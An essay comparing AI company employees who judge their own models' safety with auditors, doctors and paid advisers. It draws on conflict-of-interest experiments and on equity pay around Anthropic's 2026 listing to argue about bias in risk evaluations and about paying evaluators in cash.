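# Are AI company employees like auditors, doctors and paid advisers when they judge the safety of their own models?

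## What is known about paid professionals, and why it might apply to AI companies

An auditor who signs a company's accounts tells investors and lenders that the figures are fair. An AI company employee who signs a statement that a new model's risk is low tells the public something similar. In both cases, the organisation being judged pays the person judging it. Psychologists and accounting researchers have studied auditors in this position for decades, along with doctors who accept gifts from drug makers and analysts whose banks want business from the companies they rate. Much of this research suggests that professionals tend to favour whoever pays, often without noticing. People who judge the safety of their own employer's models might well do the same.

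Frontier AI companies, the few firms such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that develop the most capable models, make most of these judgements in-house. Their researchers test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a pathogen, and whether it deceives users or works around its instructions. Staff then write up the results in documents such as system cards, which describe a model and its test results at release, and risk reports, in which a company publicly argues how much danger its models pose and concludes with a rating such as "very low" or "low". Senior managers use these documents to decide whether to train a model further, use it inside the company or release it. Here, "safety judgement" means any conclusion that an employee or company reaches at these steps about how likely a model is to cause serious harm or whether it is safe enough to go ahead.

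### Sincere bias and knowing dishonesty

Someone has a conflict of interest when they owe others an accurate judgement but stand to gain or lose depending on what they conclude. The conflict exists even if they never give way to it. Problems start when duty and self-interest call for different actions, but the two often coincide, as Moore and Loewenstein (2004) point out in *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest*. Much of what a doctor or lawyer does is good for the client and also earns the fee.

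Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence so that it favours a conclusion one wants, usually while believing oneself fair. Moore and Loewenstein borrow the psychologist Thomas Gilovich's illustration that people who want to believe something ask "Can I believe it?", while people who do not want to believe it ask "Must I believe it?" Both questions are reasonable, but it takes much stronger evidence to answer yes to the second. A safety researcher who hopes to clear a model could do so without writing anything false, by checking tests for flaws only when their results are alarming.

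Professional codes mostly address knowing dishonesty, in which an auditor sees that the accounts are wrong and signs anyway. According to *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* in MIT Sloan Management Review, the codes assume that auditors judge the accounts accurately and face temptation when they report that judgement. Psychological research places most of the bias earlier, when auditors form the judgement. This affects which remedies work, because the threat of prison can deter someone who is considering a lie but has much less effect on someone who believes they are being honest. In an interview with Smith School of Business, the auditing researcher Salterio claimed never to have met an auditor who wanted a bribe, but to have met many who identified with the client's managers.

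### What the experiments found

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, ran three experiments on whether people can take a side and then judge impartially. One experiment tested 139 practising auditors from a Big Four accounting firm, who had five years' experience on average. Each read five short cases that US generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP) do not clearly settle. In one case, a sporting goods chain had sold one-year, three-year and lifetime memberships and counted all the fees as income immediately. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor. The other half read that they were working for a potential outside investor.

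Auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for auditors working for the investor. If the hiring party made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about four times in a hundred. The company's auditors also put more favourable figures on the disputed items, but Moore and colleagues report that this difference was not statistically significant.

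The conflict of interest in this experiment was very weak. No client existed, no fee depended on the answer, and nobody asked the auditors to defend their opinions. They also had reason to be on guard, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice. A bias that appears under these conditions is probably stronger in practice. Even so, participants in the role of the company's own auditors rejected its accounting 71 percent of the time. The bias changed some marginal judgments but not most answers.

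Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore had already described what appears to be the same experiment in a 2002 article for *Harvard Business Review*, "Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits". Accounting Today's *Paper's findings not new to profession* reports that 139 auditors judged five ambiguous cases, and that those who imagined the client had hired them were 30 percent more likely to give their approval. The 30 percent is a relative difference and expresses much the same gap as the eight percentage points. The two publications should not count as two independent results.

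Real auditors have both a financial interest in the client and a working relationship with it, so the other two experiments used members of the public to test these influences separately. Moore and colleagues put 112 people into groups of four: a buyer, a seller, and an agent to advise each. Everyone in a group read the same packet about a firm called E-Settle. Each agent first advised their buyer or seller on its price, then wrote a private valuation that only the experimenter would see. The agents were told to be as impartial as possible in this valuation. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the firm at $14 million, and an agent whose private figure came within $3 million of theirs earned an extra $3.

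The sellers' agents privately valued the firm at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The gap was about as wide in their open advice, where sellers' agents put the most a buyer should consider paying at $20.0 million on average and buyers' agents put it at $12.6 million. An agent who had shaded the public number while keeping a better one in mind would have earned money by writing down the better one in private. On the whole the agents seem to have had no better number in mind, which suggests that they were biased rather than lying.

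The form of the agents' pay did not significantly change their private valuations. Some received a flat $9, some a payment that rose with their principal's success, and some a small base fee plus whatever future business the principal chose to give them. Agents on the flat fee gained nothing from a high or low price, but their valuations still favoured their principals. In the third experiment, every agent received a flat fee, and the sellers' agents gave valuations of $16.5 million, against $11.3 million for the buyers' agents. Spending a few minutes getting acquainted with the principal made no significant difference. The valuations of agents who never met their principals were skewed in the principals' favour by $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for the other agents, but there were so few people that this difference could be chance.

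Agents had some idea that their role had affected them, but they greatly underestimated how much. In the second experiment, buyers' agents guessed that it had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'. In the third, 57 percent of agents bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the experts', but only 25 percent were right.

Paying agents for accuracy did not remove the bias. Every agent was offered the payment, so we can't tell how much it reduced the bias, and $3 is a small sum. Loewenstein and colleagues tested this more directly in experiments summarised in MIT Sloan Management Review. They gave participants the file of a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle, assigned each one the role of plaintiff or defendant, and asked them to predict the judge's award. Plaintiffs predicted much more than defendants.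 The gap did not measurably shrink when the researchers paid for accurate predictions, or when participants wrote an essay arguing the other side. Participants who were taught about the bias came to believe that their opponents would have it.

Having participants read the file before they learned which side they were on did help. They showed far less bias, and almost all the pairs quickly agreed on damages. So the bias arose as people read the evidence already knowing their side. This is a problem for AI companies, because their staff know which side they are on well before they see a new model's first test result.

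The agents had just given partisan advice publicly, and may have stuck to it in their private valuations to look consistent. Moore and colleagues accept this possibility but argue that working professionals would feel the same pressure more strongly. They also acknowledge that participants, unlike real auditors, did not risk punishment for fraud.

### Doctors and advisers

In professions other than auditing, the direction of the effect is easier to establish than its size. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) cites a series of studies as ample evidence that gifts and sponsorship from drug companies sway doctors' judgement, and notes that doctors strenuously deny this. The paper also mentions that doctors commonly refer patients to clinics and pharmacies in which they own a share. It does not estimate the size of the effect.

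Moore and Loewenstein report that in 2000, when the NASDAQ index fell 41 percent and the Standard & Poor's 500 fell 10 percent, only one in a hundred of brokerage analysts' recommendations to clients was worse than a "hold". The analysts' banks were seeking business from many of the companies being rated. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much this conflict of interest affected the recommendations, since analysts with no such ties might also have been slow to write "sell". The figure also combines unintentional bias with deliberate dishonesty. Moore and Loewenstein point to analysts who recommended shares to investors while selling their own, and whose e-mails to colleagues showed that they knew what they were doing.

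### Moral seduction, and the trouble with the field evidence

Sincere bias can gradually turn into dishonesty. In their 2006 paper, Moore and colleagues call this process moral seduction, in which pressures to slant a conclusion build up so slowly that most professionals never notice how far they have moved. In their example, an auditor might begin by allowing a practice at the edge of the rules. The next year the client goes slightly past the edge, and objecting would cast doubt on the previous year's approval. In the third year the auditor endorses accounting that clearly breaks the rules, hoping the client will correct it in time. By the fourth year the two are working together to hide what they did earlier, though the auditor never set out to commit fraud. Moore and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about how Arthur Andersen came to approve the accounts of Enron, the energy company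 whose collapse brought Andersen down.

In this account, the setting auditors work in largely shapes their judgment. Clients hire and dismiss their auditors, and auditors hope for jobs with clients. Accounting firms also sell other services to the companies they audit, and by 1999 non-audit services brought the large firms 66 percent of their revenue and 70 percent of their profit. An auditor only has to approve figures that someone else has prepared, and people are more willing to endorse a slanted proposal than to make one. Lawsuits and penalties push the other way, but they may come years later or never. Andersen had an internal body, the Professional Standards Group, to hold its auditors to account, but the firm's leaders overruled it on Enron.

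A safety team at an AI company could lower its standards in the same gradual way, by accepting a weak argument that one model is safe and then accepting much the same argument for a slightly more capable one.

Nelson (2006), in *Ameliorating conflicts of interest in auditing*, thought that Moore and colleagues had gone too far and had given too little weight to how recent reforms had changed the incentives of auditors and their clients. Nelson argued that researchers needed to learn what those reforms were doing before anyone enacted more. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was riskier than reform, and that the auditing industry had exploited arguments like Nelson's to defend itself. They may be right about policy, but their reply does not settle how strong the effect is in real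 audits.

Studies disagree on whether higher fees make auditors more lenient. Several look at going-concern opinions, in which an auditor formally warns that a client may not stay in business. Clients want to avoid these warnings, so if higher fees led to leniency, clients who pay more should receive fewer of them. *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no significant link between these warnings and non-audit fees, audit fees or total fees. But Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that higher non-audit fees went with fewer warnings in Australian audits of distressed companies. *Auditor Independence in Fact* (Church, Jenkins and colleagues, 2015) reviews experiments and studies of real audit records and describes the findings as mixed.

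Moore (2005) warned in *Conflicts of Interest in Accounting* that a study can miss a real relationship because of a small sample, noisy data or a poor measure. That is true, but a theory is also weak if it needs this defence for every null result. The E-Settle experiments provide a better defence, because they found that belonging to a side changed people's private judgements, while the form of their pay did not. If real auditors are similar, comparing high-paying with low-paying clients will reveal little, because every auditor in the sample works for the client and shares whatever bias comes with that. To test this, field researchers would need a group of auditors chosen and paid by someone other than the client, and such auditors are scarce.

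### The argument from analogy

The case for expecting the same thing at AI companies has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Professionals tend to lean towards the party that pays them, mostly without knowing it.
2. They do so under five conditions: a stake in the answer, ambiguous evidence, a respectable justification for the convenient answer, slow feedback, and weak outside checking.
3. Employees who make safety judgements at frontier AI companies meet these conditions.
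4. One should therefore expect a similar lean in their safety judgements.

The conclusion predicts an expected bias, meaning how far, and in which direction, a judge's estimate is likely to miss the truth on average because of the judge's interests. It doesn't show that any particular AI employee is biased, since one employee may be scrupulously accurate even if the average is off. Moore and colleagues, in the 2006 paper, compare looking for proof of bias in a single audit to trying to prove that smoking caused one particular smoker's lung cancer.

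The five conditions draw on lists researchers made for auditors. MIT Sloan Management Review lists flexible accounting standards, delayed harm, victims the auditor cannot identify, and people's ability to rationalise. The accounting professor James R. Martin, summarising the 2002 article, adds attachment to the client and the habit of approving other people's choices.

AI company employees seem to be in a similar position. Their salaries, careers and friendships depend on the company, and many hold shares in it. The evidence they judge is at least as ambiguous as anything in the accounting rules auditors apply (GAAP), since when a test finds no dangerous behaviour, the model may be safe or the test may be too weak. Employees can easily find respectable reasons to release a model, such as that it will help people or that a less careful rival will release one anyway. Serious harm might take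 years to appear, or might come only from a more capable successor. Outside evaluators such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute do test models and review risk reports, but they depend heavily on the access that companies choose to give them.

| | Auditor | Doctor | Financial adviser | AI company employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The audited company, through the audit firm | Patients and insurers; drug makers add gifts | The client, or a bank or fund with something to sell | The company that built the model |
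| In what form | Fees, with the prospect of consulting work | Fees for treatment, meals, travel, sponsorship | Fees, commissions, bonuses | Salary and often shares |
| Who bears the harm | Investors, lenders, the company's workers | The patient | The client | Users and the wider public, the employee included |
| Written standard | GAAP and professional codes | Medical codes and clinical guidelines | Duties to clients under securities law | Mostly the company's own safety policy, plus some new law |
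| When errors show | When a company restates its accounts or fails, often years later | Within days, or never, since patients also worsen by chance | Over years, blurred by market swings | Soon for minor faults; perhaps too late for grave ones |
| Who can check | Regulators, courts, other accountants | Other doctors, licensing boards | Regulators, or the client with a market index | Outside evaluators, within the access they obtain |

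The row on written standards looks like the AI employee's greatest disadvantage, and to some extent it is, because an outsider can check an auditor's work against a rulebook that the client did not write. But standards have helped the older professions less than one might hope. The American Medical Association's 2002 code forbade physicians to put their own financial interests above their patients' welfare, and Moore and colleagues remark that a doctor who took this seriously would work for nothing. Such a rule is of little use to people who already believe that money does not influence them.

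The experiments support the claim that professionals lean, though the best test on practising auditors found a shift of eight percentage points in cases chosen for their difficulty. The list of five conditions has weaker support, because nobody has varied all five to see whether the lean depends on them. The E-Settle agents leaned without most of them. They had no financial stake when their fee was flat, and they knew that the experimenter would compare their private figures with an expert panel's. Slow feedback and weak checking may therefore make a lean worse without being needed to start one. This mostly helps the analogy, since AI staff would not have to match auditors on every row of the table.

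The premise about AI staff is the one most likely to be wrong. Clients almost always want a clean opinion, so auditors have an interest in giving one. An AI employee may gain pay and standing by rating a model's danger "low", but may also lose if the model later does serious damage to the company, or to everyone, including the employee. The analogy predicts that staff will underestimate danger only to the extent that the gain matters more to them than the loss.

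## Shares in the company compared with fees from a client

An auditor's firm earns a fee from the client, and US rules forbid the auditor from owning any of the client's shares. Employees of frontier AI companies usually receive a large part of their pay in shares of the company whose models they judge. If a researcher's warning delays a model and lowers the share price, the researcher and nearly all their colleagues lose money. The strength of this pressure depends on how many shares employees own and how much safety decisions affect the price.

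### How equity pay works

Equity means shares in the employer, or rights to them, that staff receive as pay. It usually takes the form of stock options or restricted stock units. A stock option lets the employee buy a share later at a price fixed when the company grants the option. An employee with an option to buy at $20 gains $80 if the share price reaches $100, and nothing if it ends at $19 or zero. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a share once they have met certain conditions, and its value is the full price of the share.

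Staff rarely get the whole grant at once. On a typical American schedule, a quarter of it vests (becomes the employee's own) after a year of service, and the rest vests in monthly or quarterly steps over the next three years. Anyone who leaves early gives up the unvested part. A researcher two years into a job therefore has a financial interest in both the share price and staying employed.

Shares in a private company are hard to sell, because there is no public market and the company usually has to consent. Some companies organise sales themselves. In February 2026, Anthropic offered to buy shares from current and former staff at a company valuation of about $350 billion, with a likely total of $5 billion to $6 billion, according to *Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation* (Gülen, 2026). By the end of November, the company's stock market value was about four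 times the February valuation. Staff who sold early missed most of that rise, which gives their colleagues a reason to keep their shares at the next sale.

Insiders at a newly listed company normally agree to a lock-up, a period in which they may not sell their shares. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), batches of locked-up shares can be sold from 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February, a much larger batch after the annual results, and the rest in stages over the next year. askfuzz's *anthropic may mandate employee stock sale plans post ipo* relays a report that every employee might have to sell on a preset schedule of the kind top executives use. Such a schedule would stop staff from selling just before bad news, but they would still gain or lose with the share price until each sale date.

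An auditor's fee, unlike an employee's shares, does not rise or fall with the company's share price. The auditor's worry is losing next year's work, and an audit firm that loses one client still has many others. An AI company employee's shares are all in one company, which also pays their salary, and the shares can easily be worth more than everything else they own.

### How much staff own

Anthropic's 5,300 employees together hold an estimated $232 billion in equity, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), and each of its seven co-founders has a stake worth more than $20 billion. The average holding among employees other than the founders is about $44 million if the $232 billion leaves out the founders' stakes, and at most about $17 million if it includes them.

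The higher figure seems more accurate. NPR reports that staff other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day of trading, and MarketWatch puts the shares released under that rule at up to 315 million. That implies total holdings of roughly 3.15 billion shares, worth about $260 billion at the offer price, though the group covered by the rule also includes former employees, consultants and some directors. Individual holdings vary very widely around either average. Someone who joined in 2021 may have hundreds of millions of dollars, while someone who joined last summer may not have vested any shares.

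OpenAI is still private. Its investors valued it at $852 billion in mid-2026, according to techyes' *Anthropic has officially filed to go public* (2026). In June it filed preliminary paperwork for a listing, but NPR reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had delayed those plans. Its staff have the same kind of concentrated stake as Anthropic's, with fewer chances to sell. Without a daily share price, they also can't see how much a safety decision has reduced the value of that stake.

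Google DeepMind's staff receive shares in its parent, Alphabet, which also owns a search engine, an advertising business, YouTube and a cloud computing company. Suppose that AI models account for a fifth of Alphabet's value. A delay that took 5 percent off the value of the model business would then take 1 percent off the shares. If money drives the bias, DeepMind's evaluators should feel less pressure over any one model than Anthropic's. This would be worth testing, but the companies differ in so many other ways that simply comparing their safety ratings would not settle it.

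Shares can also carry votes on who governs the company, which no auditor has at a client. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body meant to protect the company's mission, appoints four of its seven directors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the listing documents, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita made the same point to NPR, using a hypothetical dispute over whether to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests.

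### What the law asks of auditors

Under the US Securities and Exchange Commission's independence rule, Rule 2-01 of Regulation S-X, an accountant is not independent if the audit firm, anyone on the audit team or their immediate family has a direct investment in the client, such as shares, bonds or options. The rule sets no minimum, so owning even one share breaks it. It also covers the team's superiors and the other partners in the lead partner's office.

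Regulators evidently thought that owning shares was worse than earning fees, since they banned auditors from owning shares in a client but still let the client pay them. But comparing AI company employees with auditors is a little unfair to the companies. A company's own finance staff, who prepare its accounts, may legally hold its shares, and many do. An outside auditor is supposed to catch their errors. An Anthropic employee who writes a risk report is in the position of the finance staff, but the AI industry mostly lacks an equivalent of the outside auditor.

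*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside auditors with deep access to company information. To keep these auditors independent, it calls for compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between the companies and the audit firms. It also calls for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. These safeguards would not change how the companies pay their own evaluators.

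### A worked example

All figures in this comparison are assumptions. A safety evaluator owns $20 million of the employer's shares and has $2 million in other savings. The evaluator's findings lead the company to delay a model by three months, and the share price falls 5 percent. An audit partner has $5 million in savings and earns $1 million a year, 30 percent of it from one client. The partner refuses to approve that client's accounts, the client leaves, and the partner takes two years to replace the income.

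| | AI safety evaluator | Audit partner |
|---|---|---|
| What is at stake | $20 million in shares | $300,000 a year from one client |
| Loss from an unwelcome finding | $1 million | $600,000 |
| Loss as a share of wealth | 4.5 percent | 12 percent |
| Loss from a finding so serious that it halves the company's value | $10 million | $600,000 |
| That loss as a share of wealth | 45 percent | 12 percent |

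If a finding would cause only an ordinary delay, then, the auditor may well be under more pressure than the evaluator, who loses more dollars but can better afford the loss. But the evaluator's loss grows with the seriousness of the finding, whereas an auditor loses the same client whether they uncover a huge fraud or a modest overstatement. Shares therefore put the most pressure on staff in the cases where an accurate answer matters most.

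A second difference favours the evaluator. The partner signs the opinion and directly causes the loss, while the evaluator gives one of many views that managers consider before deciding. If this evaluator's view has a one in twenty chance of deciding the matter, the expected cost of giving it falls from $1 million to $50,000. People who calculated coolly would feel little pressure at that level. But motivated reasoning does not depend on calculation, and a researcher can hope for a reassuring result without working out what an alarming one would cost.

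The 5 percent fall is the weakest assumption, because investors might see a delay as a sign of trouble or as good management.

### The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic listed its shares, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

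Anthropic gave up some time and labour. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, it had already moved dozens of technical staff to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Anthropic could still sell its existing models, so the main financial risk was falling behind competitors. It had warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress and affect its revenue growth.

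The shares rose, which is not what we would expect if investors punished caution. Nolan reports that they were up about 7 percent when the market opened. They closed up 15.86 percent at $106.45, their highest closing price since the listing, according to the Korean market report *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026). The company's value rose by $190 billion in a day. Based on NPR's total for staff holdings, employees became about $37 billion richer, or about $7 million each on average.

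Not all of this can be credited to the delay. 정 lists several other things that happened on the same day. Reuters reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and cybersecurity shares jumped. Alphabet rose 7.4 percent in a strong session for AI companies. Anthropic's own shares had dipped below the offer price the week before, which attracted bargain hunters. Part of the news was also old, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) had reported on the day of the listing that the prospectus disclosed a delay, for a similar reason, in training a new model.

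One day's trading had too many causes to show that investors like delays, but it does make it hard to believe that they greatly feared this one. They may have had little to fear. According to EconoTimes, the company had already disclosed in its prospectus that training a frontier model can take weeks or months, and a six-week delay is modest by comparison.

Staff can reasonably conclude that recommending a short delay will not ruin them, but they know very little about what a long one would do. Tallarita told NPR that if the company makes safety decisions that are bad for the bottom line, "the stock price will react", and that investors will then have reason to press the company. A finding that Anthropic should stop developing stronger models altogether would be a proper test of this prediction, because its shares are priced on the expectation of large future profits, most of which would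 come from models that do not exist yet.

### Would fear of a disaster keep shareholders careful?

Defenders of equity pay reply that a disaster caused by the company's model would destroy the value of its shares, which gives anyone who holds them a strong reason to prevent one. They therefore expect staff who own shares to be more careful than staff on a flat salary.

Owning shares does give employees a reason to be cautious about harms that come quickly and can be traced to the company. If a model leaked customers' data or helped criminals break into a bank, the company might face lawsuits and lose contracts within weeks, and its shareholders would lose money.

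It works much less well for the gravest harms, because a shareholder can lose only what the shares are worth. Suppose that releasing a model raises the share price by a fraction *g* if all goes well, and that with probability *p* the model causes a disaster that wipes out the company. A shareholder who cares only about the average financial result will favour release when

*g*(1 − *p*) > *p*, which is the same as *p* < *g*/(1 + *g*).

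If a successful release adds 10 percent to the share price, the shareholder should accept any chance of disaster below about 9 percent. If the disaster would also do damage to other people worth nine times the value of the company, the acceptable chance drops to about 1 percent, counting only the shareholders' gain as a benefit. Benefits to users would raise that figure somewhat. For any risk between the two thresholds, release is in the shareholder's interest but not the public's.

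Timing weakens the argument further. Staff who expect to sell most of their shares within a year or two have little financial reason to worry about harm that would appear in five. And the model that does the damage might belong to a competitor, or might be a more capable successor built with methods that today's judgement allowed through. (A disaster large enough to kill the shareholders is a different matter, since money is then the least of what they lose.)

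Stock options make the incentive worse. Someone with an option to buy a share at $20 gains from every dollar the price rises above $20, but loses no more if a disaster takes the share to zero than if a weak year takes it to $19. This rewards taking risks, and there is some evidence that it affects product safety.

### Evidence from other companies

Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak studied chief executives' pay and product recalls in *Throwing Caution to the Wind* (2015). They reasoned that stock options would make executives less cautious by giving them a share of the gains from moving fast while protecting them from much of the loss. Companies whose chief executives received more of their pay in options later had more recalls. The link was weaker when the chief executive had founded the company or led it for a long time.

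This is the closest evidence there is on equity and safety, but it shows only a correlation. Boards may give more options in fast-growing businesses, which might have more recalls for other reasons. The study also concerns the people who set a company's priorities, and it can't show whether an engineer with shares misjudges the danger of a product. If the result carries over to AI, it applies mainly to senior managers, and the finding about founders would be mildly reassuring for Anthropic, whose founders still run it.

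*Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), by Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz, examines ordinary employees' judgement more directly. It analyses markets in which staff at Google, Ford and a third company bet on business questions, such as whether a project would finish on time. The markets generally did well and beat the companies' own expert forecasts. Their most notable flaw was that prices at Google overstated the chance of outcomes that were good for Google. An earlier study of the Google markets, by Cowgill, Zitzewitz and Justin Wolfers, found that new employees tended to bet on the optimistic side, and that the optimism was significantly stronger on days when Google's share price was rising.

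A one-day rise in the share price is almost no evidence of whether a particular project will ship on time, so it should have little effect on an employee's forecast. It apparently did affect forecasts, even though the bets paid only small prizes. The cause might be employees' greater wealth or just a good mood in the office. Either would matter for a safety team that finishes its assessment in a week when the company's value has risen by $190 billion.

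In the same research, the errors shrank over time, and experienced traders bet against them. But Google's forecasters found out within weeks or months whether they had been right, and could learn from the result. Someone who judges that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe may never get such feedback.

### Paying risk evaluators in cash

The simplest remedy is to pay risk evaluators in cash instead of shares. AI safety researchers, including some who work at the companies, began arguing publicly about this in 2024. Supporters argue that nearly everyone whose job is to warn about risks stands to lose a large sum by doing so, and that a company could end this conflict by changing how it pays a small number of people.

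Cost is a poor objection to paying evaluators in cash instead of shares. If a company had 100 evaluators who each received $600,000 a year in shares, the switch would take $60 million a year, and Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. A fair exchange is harder to arrange, because shares granted at February's valuation of $350 billion have since multiplied in value. Evaluators on cash would watch colleagues who build the models grow far richer, and some able researchers would choose to build models instead. The company would also have to decide who counts as an evaluator, and people could no longer move easily between safety work and other teams.

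Another objection is that shares make a warning believable. An evaluator who says "stop" and loses a lot of money as a result is plainly not speaking for gain. Economists call this a costly signal, an act people trust because the person who performs it loses something by it. Colleagues who own shares may also listen more readily to someone who will share their loss, whereas they might come to see someone on a separate pay scale as an outsider. This matters a good deal if the main danger is that managers ignore warnings. The person who made this objection most fully still concluded that, given how the companies actually work, they should pay risk evaluators in cash.

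The objection is right about warnings, but it leaves out how shares affect reassurance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one model in ten is dangerous. An evaluator paid in cash raises the alarm for 80 percent of dangerous models and 20 percent of safe ones. An evaluator with shares needs stronger evidence, and raises it for 50 percent of dangerous models and 5 percent of safe ones. The same pattern holds whenever shares make an evaluator less willing to raise the alarm in roughly this way.

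| | Evaluator paid in cash | Evaluator with shares |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is dangerous, after an alarm | 31 percent | 53 percent |
| Chance that the model is dangerous, after an all-clear | 2.7 percent | 5.5 percent |
| Dangerous models that get an all-clear | 1 in 5 | 1 in 2 |

Owning shares makes an employee's warning about a model more credible, but it makes an assurance that the model is safe less credible, and AI companies mostly publish assurances. Such a warning is also less useful outside the company, where many people assume that talk of extinction is a form of advertising and so don't see it as going against the employee's financial interest. These people can more easily trust an evaluator who owns no shares.

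No AI company has rules complete enough to make persuasion unnecessary, so how much the person reporting a risk has lost still matters as a signal. In a sound process it would not matter, because evaluators would estimate the risk and the company would act on rules it had set in advance.

The argument may exaggerate the importance of money. An Anthropic employee who holds shares admitted in this debate to being biased by social surroundings, a secure and prestigious job, the wish not to hurt people's feelings and the pleasure of being an insider. The employee said that equity adds only a tiny fraction to these biases, and could not recall thinking about the shares when arguing internally for steps that would cost the company money. The employee did not claim that colleagues were the same.

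The reply was that people are not aware of everything that influences them, so failing to notice an influence is weak evidence against it. The E-Settle experiments support this, because the agents in them greatly underestimated how much their role had influenced them. The employee conceded that outsiders had no reason to be convinced.

But the same experiments support the employee's ranking of the causes, because even agents on a flat fee favoured their own side. If AI staff are similar, an evaluator paid in cash would still lean towards the company because they belong to it. The experiments involved only a few dollars, and nobody has tested whether pay remains unimportant when it reaches tens of millions. I don't think either result is decisive.

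Staff who see the conflict of interest clearly may still take the shares. One new recruit to Anthropic publicly explained that the money could go to good causes, and could also provide security, freedom to change careers, help for family and funding for independent projects. The recruit planned to accept the equity for now, to live so that leaving the company or seeing its shares collapse would be bearable, and to reconsider if the role or the situation changed.

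Living modestly is a safeguard, because losing money hurts less when no one needs it to pay a mortgage. Reconsidering later is a weaker safeguard, because by then the person will own more shares and have spent longer among colleagues who own them. The recruit also usefully distinguished two effects of owning shares. Shares can distort someone's estimate of the risk, and they can lead someone whose estimate is accurate to prefer the choice that is better for shareholders than for the world. Better testing would help only with the first effect.

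Paying evaluators in cash instead of shares would cost little, and it would remove one source of pressure on them and one reason for outsiders to doubt their results. It would not change the financial incentives of the people who receive their reports. Anthropic's founders each have a stake in the company worth more than $20 billion, and they have far more say than any evaluator over whether it trains and releases a model.

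### Shares pledged to charity

Many Anthropic employees have promised part of their equity to charity, and the company matches their gifts. Relatively early employees could pledge up to half of their equity, matched three to one. Later employees could pledge up to a quarter, matched one to one. The sums are large enough to show up in the company's accounts. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, describes a non-cash expense that Anthropic disclosed to prospective investors and what the giving costs shareholders.

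A pledge to charity may strengthen the conflict of interest if the company matches it in shares, even though it reduces the employee's own stake. Suppose the evaluator with $20 million in shares is an early employee who pledges half. The evaluator's own loss from a 5 percent fall in the price drops from $1 million to $500,000. But the charities are now due $10 million from the evaluator and $30 million from the company. If the match is also in shares, the same fall costs them $2 million. The total that depends on the share price, and that the evaluator presumably cares about, rises from $20 million to $50 million.

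The pledge could make the evaluator more or less biased, depending on what motivates them. It lowers the stakes for someone who mainly wants to be rich but raises them for someone who mainly wants to do good, as many people who join an AI company to work on safety do. Those people also have a better excuse for their bias, because hoping that a model will pass its tests so that the shares can pay for malaria treatment feels morally right. Someone who noticed they were hoping for the same result so that they could buy an expensive house might be embarrassed and correct for it.

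Refusing shares would not entirely remove such a person's interest in the share price. The Anthropic employee who played down equity pointed out that colleagues' pledges go to much the same causes, and that their combined holdings are far larger than any one person's. An evaluator who owned no shares would still know that a fall in the share price meant less money for work they believe in.

Selling the shares would help. If a charity sells donated shares as soon as it receives them, neither the charity nor the good the donor hopes to do with that money depends on the company any longer. Most of Anthropic's staff and the causes they support have to wait until the lock-up ends, and the company plans to decide in January whether its next model is ready to train.

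## Which answer serves the employee's interest

Clients pay auditors and want them to approve the accounts, so auditors are likely to lean towards approval. For AI company employees, the direction depends on the question. An interest in the company's success favours judging a particular model safe to release, and usually favours a high estimate of its capabilities. It could favour either a high or a low estimate of how dangerous AI will become in future.

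### The convenient answer to each question

Staff who decide whether a model is safe to release are most like auditors. A company earns nothing from a model it holds back, and competitors may win customers in the meantime. Staff who own shares have some reason to fear quick, visible harm to customers, but for most releases, the answer that serves their interest is that the model is safe.

A more capable model sells better and attracts investors and researchers. A startup founder interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) said AI companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and so have to manage investors' expectations. More sceptical researchers in the same study thought this gave the companies a reason to exaggerate what their models can do.

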